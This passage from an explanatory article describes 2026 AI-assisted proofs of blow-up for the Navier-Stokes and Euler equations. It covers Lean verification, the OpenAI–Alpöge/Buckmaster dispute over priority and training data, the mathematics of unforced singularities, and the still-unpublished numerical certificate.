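Such errors do occur. In January 2026, members of the Lean community's forum discussed an earlier public formal statement of the Navier-Stokes problem that they considered wrong (Lean Zulip chat archive, 2026). A statement is far easier to check than a proof. A mathematician who knows some Lean has to read only the theorem and the definitions it uses, because the kernel checks the thousands of steps in the proof.

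### Outside checks

The forum had already discussed how to handle a claimed proof of a famous problem. In a December 2025 thread in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2025), Jason Rute called for agreed ways of specifying target theorems and for thorough testing of Comparator. This tool takes a file that contains only the target theorem and checks that a submitted proof establishes exactly that theorem, without extra assumptions. The thread also recommended that target files rely only on Mathlib, which reduces the risk of errors in definitions written specially for the problem.

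OpenAI followed part of this advice. The guide to its *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository explains how to check the proofs with Comparator and summarises the formal theorems, which are alternatives C and D for every positive viscosity. As in Fefferman's description of the problem, the theorem for unbounded space excludes only flows whose kinetic energy stays bounded, while the theorem for periodic space has no energy condition. The summary does not list his other requirements, such as an incompressible starting velocity and a force that fades with distance, so readers have to look for them in the definitions. OpenAI's written proof meets these two requirements because the fluid starts at rest and the force vanishes outside a bounded region.

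A Comparator run can confirm that OpenAI's proof establishes the target in OpenAI's files, but a person has to compare that target with Fefferman's text. This comparison is more important because another language model, GPT-6 Astra, did the formalisation.

On the evening of the announcement, eChai Ventures noted that nobody outside the company had yet checked the proof or its formal version. Mathematicians have since worked closely with the written proof. Lei and Ren rewrote it, and Constantin and colleagues showed why the flow depends on its force. This work also reduces the risk from an error in the formal statement. If the written proof establishes alternative C as Fefferman defines it, such an error would weaken the computer check, but the theorem would still hold.

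Tao read Alpöge and Buckmaster's papers before their release and called the results "a remarkable achievement". The pair treated verification in Lean as a condition for publishing. They withheld their result on Navier-Stokes with weakened friction because its verification had not finished, and they also had no presentable write-up. But Buckmaster did not think a formal proof was enough. In an email to OpenAI on 3 September, he wrote that people should first read a mathematical argument in the usual form, "rather than just a formal certificate".

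### The dispute over priority and data

Buckmaster wrote that email because a rumour was spreading that Anthropic had solved a major open problem, and because Alpöge had heard that information about their progress had reached OpenAI. He wrote that the two had results they would post shortly, but named neither the equations nor the method. The OpenAI mathematician who received the email asked for details "to avoid competing" and offered computing power. By then OpenAI's agents had been running for about two days.

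On 6 September, Buckmaster learned that OpenAI had a forced blow-up for Navier-Stokes. He calls the word "forced" a red flag, because he knew of almost nobody else working on that route. He thinks one does not arrive at it in a few days by giving a model the problem statement.

OpenAI's account offers another explanation. The company gave its agents all four alternatives, two of which allow a force, so some groups of agents would have tried the forced problem without any hint. The public rumour did not contain the method either. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI systems, found that every version he could trace led back to someone at OpenAI. He learned that the original rumour was that Claude had proved Navier-Stokes and the Hodge conjecture, another prize problem, to be true. For Navier-Stokes, that would mean proving that fluids stay smooth, the opposite of what the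 pair were trying to show. It is still unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had heard anything more specific.

Comparing the proofs has not settled the matter, and similarity cannot show where an idea came from. OpenAI says that the proofs differ significantly. At a press briefing reported in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck said that OpenAI had solved Euler by totally different means but that its Navier-Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Alpöge, who had just begun to read it, thought it looked closer to another Euler proof he and Buckmaster had than to their published one.

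Throughout the project the pair had put their private drafts into Codex, so OpenAI's systems had processed them. Buckmaster asked whether these sessions had reached the internal model. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer when he asked about training. He writes that he does not know whether OpenAI used their data and that he is not accusing anyone.

OpenAI replied on 8 September that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release. It said it thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. The Belgian researcher points out that a draft still contains its mathematics after the names are removed. The next evening, according to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI told The New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex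 prompts of the past two months to have influenced the system, including through training.

As worded, that denial covers the August breakthrough and the drafts that followed it, but not the earlier months of the project or Alpöge's prompts. OpenAI has not published evidence that would let outsiders test the denial. Buckmaster read OpenAI's remark that it had been training the model since 28 August as an admission that it had used data from after his discovery. But the remark gives only the dates of the training, not the age or source of the data.

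*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that OpenAI may train on content from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but excludes business accounts by default. TNW says the agents' logs would help settle the question, as would knowing which products and plans the pair used and whether that data was eligible for training. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts. In *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit wants mathematicians to demand public documentation of the agents, training data, prompts and dates. This documentation would also help others use the methods.

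Buckmaster says OpenAI made him two offers in calls on 6 September. In the first, the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post Navier-Stokes a day later. In the second, Buckmaster alone would write a paper presenting OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof. He also says that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author, and that he was asked "Why would you ruin your career?" when he threatened to go public.

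Bubeck denies ever trying to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. He says he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof. He has apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career. So both men agree that Alpöge's employer was the obstacle to joint work. TNW found no independent examination of either account.

Priority is less disputed. OpenAI recognises that Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the forced Euler result first, and claims the Navier-Stokes result for itself. Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal for his part in the underlying programme.

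### A different kind of AI from the one in the June report

The neural networks that Howlett described in June produce a numerical candidate for a flow. They do not read or write mathematics, so the proof has to come from elsewhere. A language model works with text, including published proofs and computer code, and can write the proof itself without computing a flow.

The two methods also fail differently. Nothing in a network's search shows whether a small residual is misleading. A language model can write a long, convincing argument with a false step, but once someone has settled the exact statement to be proved, Lean can reject the argument without a human reader. An argument that passes may still be hard to follow.

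Anima Anandkumar's team announced its neural-network candidate for the unforced Euler equations in the same week, work that Tao described as using relatively little AI. In a post that eChai Ventures reproduces, she still called physics-informed AI, the older approach, a critical ingredient and wrote that language models "lack such physical grounding". The forced proofs count against her view, at least for problems of this type. OpenAI's vortex has a simple physical explanation in terms of inflow, spin and friction, and agents working with text and code arrived at it.

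### Origin of the ideas and understanding of the proofs

Alpöge and Buckmaster's theorems clearly extend the layer cascade of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. It is less clear how much OpenAI's flow owes to that work. Quanta Magazine reported that both groups relied heavily on it, but Lei and Ren distinguish OpenAI's flow from a cascade.

The historical section of the manuscript that OpenAI released on 8 September cites earlier work on the instability of rotating flows, on waves in a viscous shear flow and on oscillations that produce a prescribed stress, but it does not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. The cited work corresponds closely to the pulses in the proof, so much of the agents' achievement may lie in combining known ideas. OpenAI's separate paper on the Euler equations does cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Five days after the release, Popular AI wrote that the Navier-Stokes paper also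 presents its work as part of their line of research, which suggests that OpenAI had revised it.

Understanding came later than either proof. Tao had warned of this on 3 September, before either group announced anything. In a series of posts about a hypothetical AI solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, he described a company that runs the whole search in private with enormous computing power. This would technically solve the problem but add almost nothing to mathematics. OpenAI's release came close to this scenario in its secrecy and scale, but the company published a readable proof with a physical explanation, from which Constantin and colleagues drew a new theorem within nine days.

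Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed their method without AI. "I don't use AI: I have Luis," Córdoba likes to joke. On the day of OpenAI's announcement he told Scientific American that the two were "a little bit in shock". Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that, until fairly recently, AI had not suited the way he works and that he would clearly have to adapt. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," he said, adding that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

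## Blow-up without an external force

In October 2026 Fan Zheng proved blow-up without a force for fluid seeping through a porous medium. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released two more proofs, one for the Navier-Stokes equations and one, written with Matei Coiculescu, for the Euler equations. The Navier-Stokes result disproves alternatives A and B of the prize question. Zheng's proof and the Euler proof use layer cascades, while the Navier-Stokes proof starts from a numerical candidate.

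### What has to replace the force

In the forced cascades, the force creates each new layer just before the older layers amplify it. The force also absorbs the errors, and Laín-Sanclemente notes that these include the error from cutting a wave off at its edges.

Without a force, the starting flow determines everything that happens until the blow-up, because smooth solutions are unique. The mathematician can choose only that flow, so it must already contain the beginnings of every later layer and the adjustments that will cancel the errors. But a cascade works by amplifying small disturbances, so it amplifies errors too.

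A toy equation shows the way out. Suppose that an error x obeys

dx/dt = 10x + 0.001

from time 0 to time 1. If x starts at 0, it grows to about 2.2. If one instead requires x to be 0 at time 1 and works backwards, the starting value is about −0.0001, and x never gets larger than that in size. A tiny change at the start prevents an error about 22,000 times as large at the end. Zheng and the authors of the Euler proof both choose their corrections in this way, by fixing a condition at the end and working out what the starting flow must be.

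### The porous-medium equation

The porous-medium equation is the simplest case because the density alone determines the velocity. Zheng (2026), in *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing*, constructs a smooth starting density in a two-dimensional periodic square. The flow stays smooth until a finite time, when the vertical density gradient and one component of the velocity gradient become infinite at the origin. The density itself approaches a continuous limit.

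Each layer consists of fine stripes of denser and lighter fluid. If g is the size of the layer's density gradient, p the pressure of the older flow and s the distance along the stripes, then to leading order

d(log g)/dt = −∂²p/∂s²

as one follows the fluid. The layer therefore grows where the pressure has a peak along the stripes. An older layer creates such a peak if its dense fluid lies above its light fluid and its density gradient G points almost straight up.

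Because the older layer's tilt δ is small, the new layer turns much more slowly than it grows, at a rate proportional to δG rather than G. By the time it has turned through a large angle, its gradient has grown by a factor of roughly e^(1/δ), up to a constant in the exponent. Halving the tilt squares this factor. The turn also brings the new layer into the position it needs to amplify the next one, so no external force has to move it there.

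Zheng keeps the second derivative of the pressure at or below 1 in every direction. By the growth formula, a layer's gradient then cannot shrink faster than e^(−t), so a layer that starts growing at time 1 from a gradient of 10⁻²⁰ had a gradient of at most 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ at time 0. The starting density can therefore contain all the layers at once, each extremely weak.

A new layer could break this limit on the pressure. Where its profile rises, the layer lowers the second derivative of the pressure, which helps the next layer, but where the profile falls, the layer raises that derivative. A sine wave falls as steeply as it rises, so Zheng instead uses a profile that rises steeply over a short distance and falls back slowly. If the rise takes up 1% of each period, the average downward slope is only 1/99 of the average upward slope. The unwanted contributions of all the layers then add up to a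 small total.

To remove the remaining errors, Zheng expands the correction to each layer in inverse powers of the layer's frequency. At each order, one part of the correction oscillates with the stripes and can start from zero. The other part varies slowly. It arises because products of two oscillations need not average to zero, and the starting density must cancel it.

To find it, Zheng follows how the correction displaces particles of fluid, requires the displacement to vanish at the end of the stage, and solves for it backwards in time. The limit on the pressure keeps the displacement from growing by more than a factor of e per unit of time, apart from what the errors add. The displacement at time 0 gives the change in the starting density. After finitely many such corrections, a further argument produces an exact solution without force, to which Zheng adds the next layer.

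Zheng's equation is easier to explain, but he writes that earlier work on the unforced Euler equations motivated this choice of starting data.

### The Euler theorem

Alpöge and colleagues prove that, in a three-dimensional periodic box, some smooth initial velocity produces an Euler flow that stays smooth only until a finite time T. As time approaches T, the speed stays bounded but the vorticity at the origin tends to infinity. Away from the origin, the flow can continue smoothly through time T. The velocity is odd, meaning that it has equal size and opposite direction at x and −x. The fluid at the origin therefore never moves, and each finer wave can be placed around that point.

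The construction starts from a steady shear,

U = sin(2πx₂) (e₁ + ρe₃)

where e₁ and e₃ are unit vectors along two of the axes and ρ is small. The fluid slides in flat sheets, mostly in one direction and slightly in another. This flow solves the Euler equations with no pressure at all. The first wave grows on it, and each later wave grows on the waves before it.

The building blocks are Craik-Criminale waves, which take their name from two researchers in fluid dynamics. Close to the origin, the older flow is nearly linear, so its velocity is Dx for some matrix D that depends on time. Adding a plane wave gives

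u = Dx + a F(k·x)

where k is perpendicular to the wave's crests, with a length equal to its frequency, F is the wave's profile, and a gives its strength and direction. Since a is perpendicular to k, the wave, like the ripples in the forced cascades, does not distort itself. The sum solves the Euler equations exactly if a and k follow two ordinary differential equations.

The strong shear of the previous wave, of strength S, and a weaker velocity gradient left by still older waves, of strength B, together make a new wave grow at a rate of about √(2BS). If B is 1 and S is a million, the rate is about 1,400.

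A third quantity, a small fraction ε of B, slowly turns the new wave. As the wave turns, the effect of pressure on it changes sign, and its growth ends. By then the wave has grown by a factor of at least about e^(1/√ε), which is 22,000 for ε = 0.01 and nearly 500 million for ε = 0.0025. For the initial shear, ε equals ρ.

The new wave must both grow and lie at the correct angle to the older flow for the next step. In the Boussinesq proof, the force set this angle. Here, the turning that ends the wave's growth also brings it to the correct angle. As the wave turns, the ratio ε for the next wave falls, and Alpöge and colleagues start the next wave when ε reaches a value chosen in advance. They choose a smaller value each time, so every wave grows by a larger factor than the one before.

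Each wave's frequency is at least the 640th power of the previous wave's, so after a wave of frequency 10, the next would have a frequency of at least 10⁶⁴⁰. A numerical search could hardly have found this blow-up, because no simulation could resolve two successive waves.

### Removing the errors in the Euler flow

Alpöge and colleagues, like Zheng, control the pressure with a lopsided wave profile. Its slope is 1 at the origin, where the next wave needs it, and only slightly negative elsewhere. This shape also lowers the wave's speed without weakening the shear at its centre.

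The velocity corrections must also satisfy an end condition. They change each particle's path, but every particle must still arrive, to first order, at the place it would have reached without them. In an Euler flow the pressure determines the fluid's acceleration, so the problem resembles finding the initial velocity of a thrown ball, given where it starts and where it must land.

The limit on the pressure ensures that this problem has exactly one answer. For a single particle with displacement ξ and constant pressure curvature h, the equation without any error to correct is

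d²ξ/dt² + hξ = 0

If the curvature h is π², the path ξ = sin(πt) is zero at both time 0 and time 1, so fixing the endpoints does not determine the starting velocity. Alpöge and colleagues exclude such paths by keeping the curvature at or below 1 and the time interval no longer than 1. They set no matching lower limit on the curvature. Negative curvature makes disturbances grow, which the cascade needs, and fixing both endpoints still determines the starting velocity in that case.

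Each wave receives several levels of correction. Up to factors that depend on the older flow, each level is smaller than the one before by a factor of the wave's frequency to the power 2/3, or about 10,000 for a frequency of 10⁶. Unlike Zheng, who adds each layer to an exact solution, Alpöge and colleagues work with approximate solutions and pass the remaining error on to the next step.

That error includes the effect of switching on a new wave shortly before it grows, which cannot happen in a real flow without a force. The next step repairs it by changing the starting velocity slightly. The errors shrink to zero along the sequence, so the limit satisfies the Euler equations exactly. Each step also changes a certain number of the velocity's derivatives only slightly, and that number increases without limit, so the starting flow is smooth.

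### Authorship of the Euler proof

OpenAI had already solved the unforced Euler problem in September, in a paper that uses the same type of wave. Alpöge and colleagues write that, before OpenAI released that paper, Alpöge and Buckmaster had finished another proof for Euler with a smooth force, using the same mechanism and reduced equations. They say the two had also developed much of the argument for removing the force while working on Navier-Stokes with weakened friction. Neither piece of work had been released, so outsiders cannot use it to check who had which idea first.

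According to their statement on AI, Anthropic models wrote the first version of the proof for the case without an external force, using the drafts on forced Euler and on weakened friction. That version was long and hard to read. The three mathematicians then rewrote it with Claude and Codex over many revisions, and replaced parts of the argument with their own ideas, which the models worked out in detail. The finished paper is a little over 50 pages, and a public repository contains a proof in Lean.

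On 20 November, Tao described the result as a human-readable proof written with heavy AI assistance. He ordered three new results by how well mathematicians had digested them, listing this one first and the Navier-Stokes proof second.

### The Navier-Stokes proof

Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that Alpöge and Buckmaster's 79-page paper establishes blow-up from smooth starting flows, in both unbounded and periodic space, with no outside force. According to Tao's summary, the pair first computed an approximate solution that is discretely self-similar, then used rigorous estimates to show that an exact solution lies nearby.

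A discretely self-similar flow repeats its shape each time it has shrunk by a fixed factor, but may change shape in between. If the factor is 2, the Navier-Stokes flow looks the same at half the size and twice the speed once the time left before blow-up has fallen to a quarter.

The theorems of Nečas, Růžička and Šverák and of Tsai rule out fixed profiles that decay with distance, but they do not apply to profiles that pulsate. A pulsating profile is harder to compute because it still depends on time, so the unknown is a whole cycle of shapes instead of a single one.

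Another group used the same idea that autumn for a wave equation in which the nonlinear term opposes large waves. *Finite-time blow-up for the real-valued defocusing energy-supercritical NLW* (2026) reports that the group found no smooth real profile of fixed shape, and that a maximum principle rules one out in some cases. The group instead proved blow-up with a pulsating profile for three combinations of dimension and nonlinearity.

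In September, Tao called the search for a numerical candidate the more "mainstream" approach to blow-up and warned that proving such a candidate stable might take enormous effort. In November, he said the Navier-Stokes proof followed one of the paths experts had expected. Neither he nor Faisal says how Alpöge and Buckmaster computed their approximate solution, so we can't tell from the proof whether a neural network would have been suitable.

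### The numerical certificate

The pair also published a Lean proof of roughly 600,000 lines in about 2,270 files, but Faisal says it assumes that a particular numerical profile exists. The certificate, which contains the data describing this profile, was not public on 21 November 2026. According to the paper, it would follow soon.

The Lean files therefore prove that if a profile with certain properties exists, it leads to a blow-up. Lean has checked the long argument from this assumption to the blow-up, where a mistake in a proof written by a language model would be hardest to find, but it has not checked that such a profile exists. If none existed, the conditional statement would still be true, but it would not show that a fluid can blow up.

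A separate program is supposed to close this gap using interval arithmetic with 128-bit numbers instead of the usual 64-bit ones. Faisal reports that this check was also unpublished, so people outside the team could not run it on that date. It was not part of the Lean proof either. According to the repository, after a late patch, "the patched package was not rebuilt" before release. This matters less, because anyone with the published Lean files can rebuild them.

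The paper gave a hash of the certificate, a short code computed from the file's contents, instead of the certificate itself. Changing the file would almost certainly change the hash, so once the certificate is public, readers can use the hash to confirm that it is the file the pair had on 20 November. The hash does not show that the profile satisfies the required bounds.

The proof for the wave equation also relies on interval arithmetic, but its code is public, so other mathematicians can examine and rerun the calculation. The Euler proof needs no certificate because it contains no numerical profile. As of 21 November, the two results that Alpöge and Buckmaster released together therefore differed in how they could be checked.

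Buckmaster explained the timing on the day of release, writing, "After last time, we couldn't risk waiting." He called the write-up unpolished and heavily assisted by language models. Tao considered the paper technically readable and its strategy broadly clear, but thought it needed more work to become a properly written proof.

### How the new singularities relate to the February theorem

The theorem of Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol concerns axisymmetric Euler flows with a fixed profile, and requires a similarity exponent γ of at least 1/2. It does not apply to the new Euler flow, which consists of plane waves in a periodic box. This flow is not symmetric about an axis, and it has no fixed profile because finer waves keep taking over from coarser ones.

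Friction would nevertheless overwhelm it. After a wave of frequency 10, the next has a frequency of at least 10⁶⁴⁰, and friction would damp it at a rate of about ν × 10¹²⁸⁰, where ν is the viscosity. The older flow could amplify it at a rate of at most about 10⁵, because the flow's speed is bounded and Alpöge and colleagues remove all its frequencies above 10⁵, the fifth power of the earlier wave's frequency. The next wave therefore needs at least about 10⁻⁵ of a time unit to grow. A self-similar pattern that had shrunk to a size of 10⁻⁶⁴⁰ with that much time left would have a γ of at least 128. This comparison is only rough, since the flow has no single exponent, but it puts the flow far above the threshold of 1/2.

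Alpöge and Buckmaster started their Navier-Stokes proof from a different kind of flow instead of following the plan of adding friction to an Euler blow-up. Some ideas from work on weakened friction also helped them remove the force from the Euler equations.

A Navier-Stokes flow can repeat itself exactly only if its size shrinks in proportion to the square root of the time left before blow-up. The discretely self-similar flow therefore has an average exponent of 1/2, which is within the February bound for viscous flow (γ ≤ 1/2).

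Other theorems restrict the flow further. If the profile's speed falls off in inverse proportion to distance, the flow satisfies the Type I bound of Pineau and Vicol. Axisymmetric flows that satisfy this bound cannot blow up, so this flow could not be axisymmetric, and a search restricted to axisymmetric flows, like most of the neural-network searches, would have missed it. The factor by which the flow shrinks in each cycle also could not be too close to 1.

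At this rate friction does not fade, so the equation for the profile includes it from the start. This fits the interplay between viscosity and flow that Vicol expected in June, but does not show that friction helps the fluid blow up. A flow could also reach a singularity at this rate while friction opposed it throughout. For the unforced flow, Tao's summary gives the strategy of the proof but no physical account comparable to the one for OpenAI's vortex.
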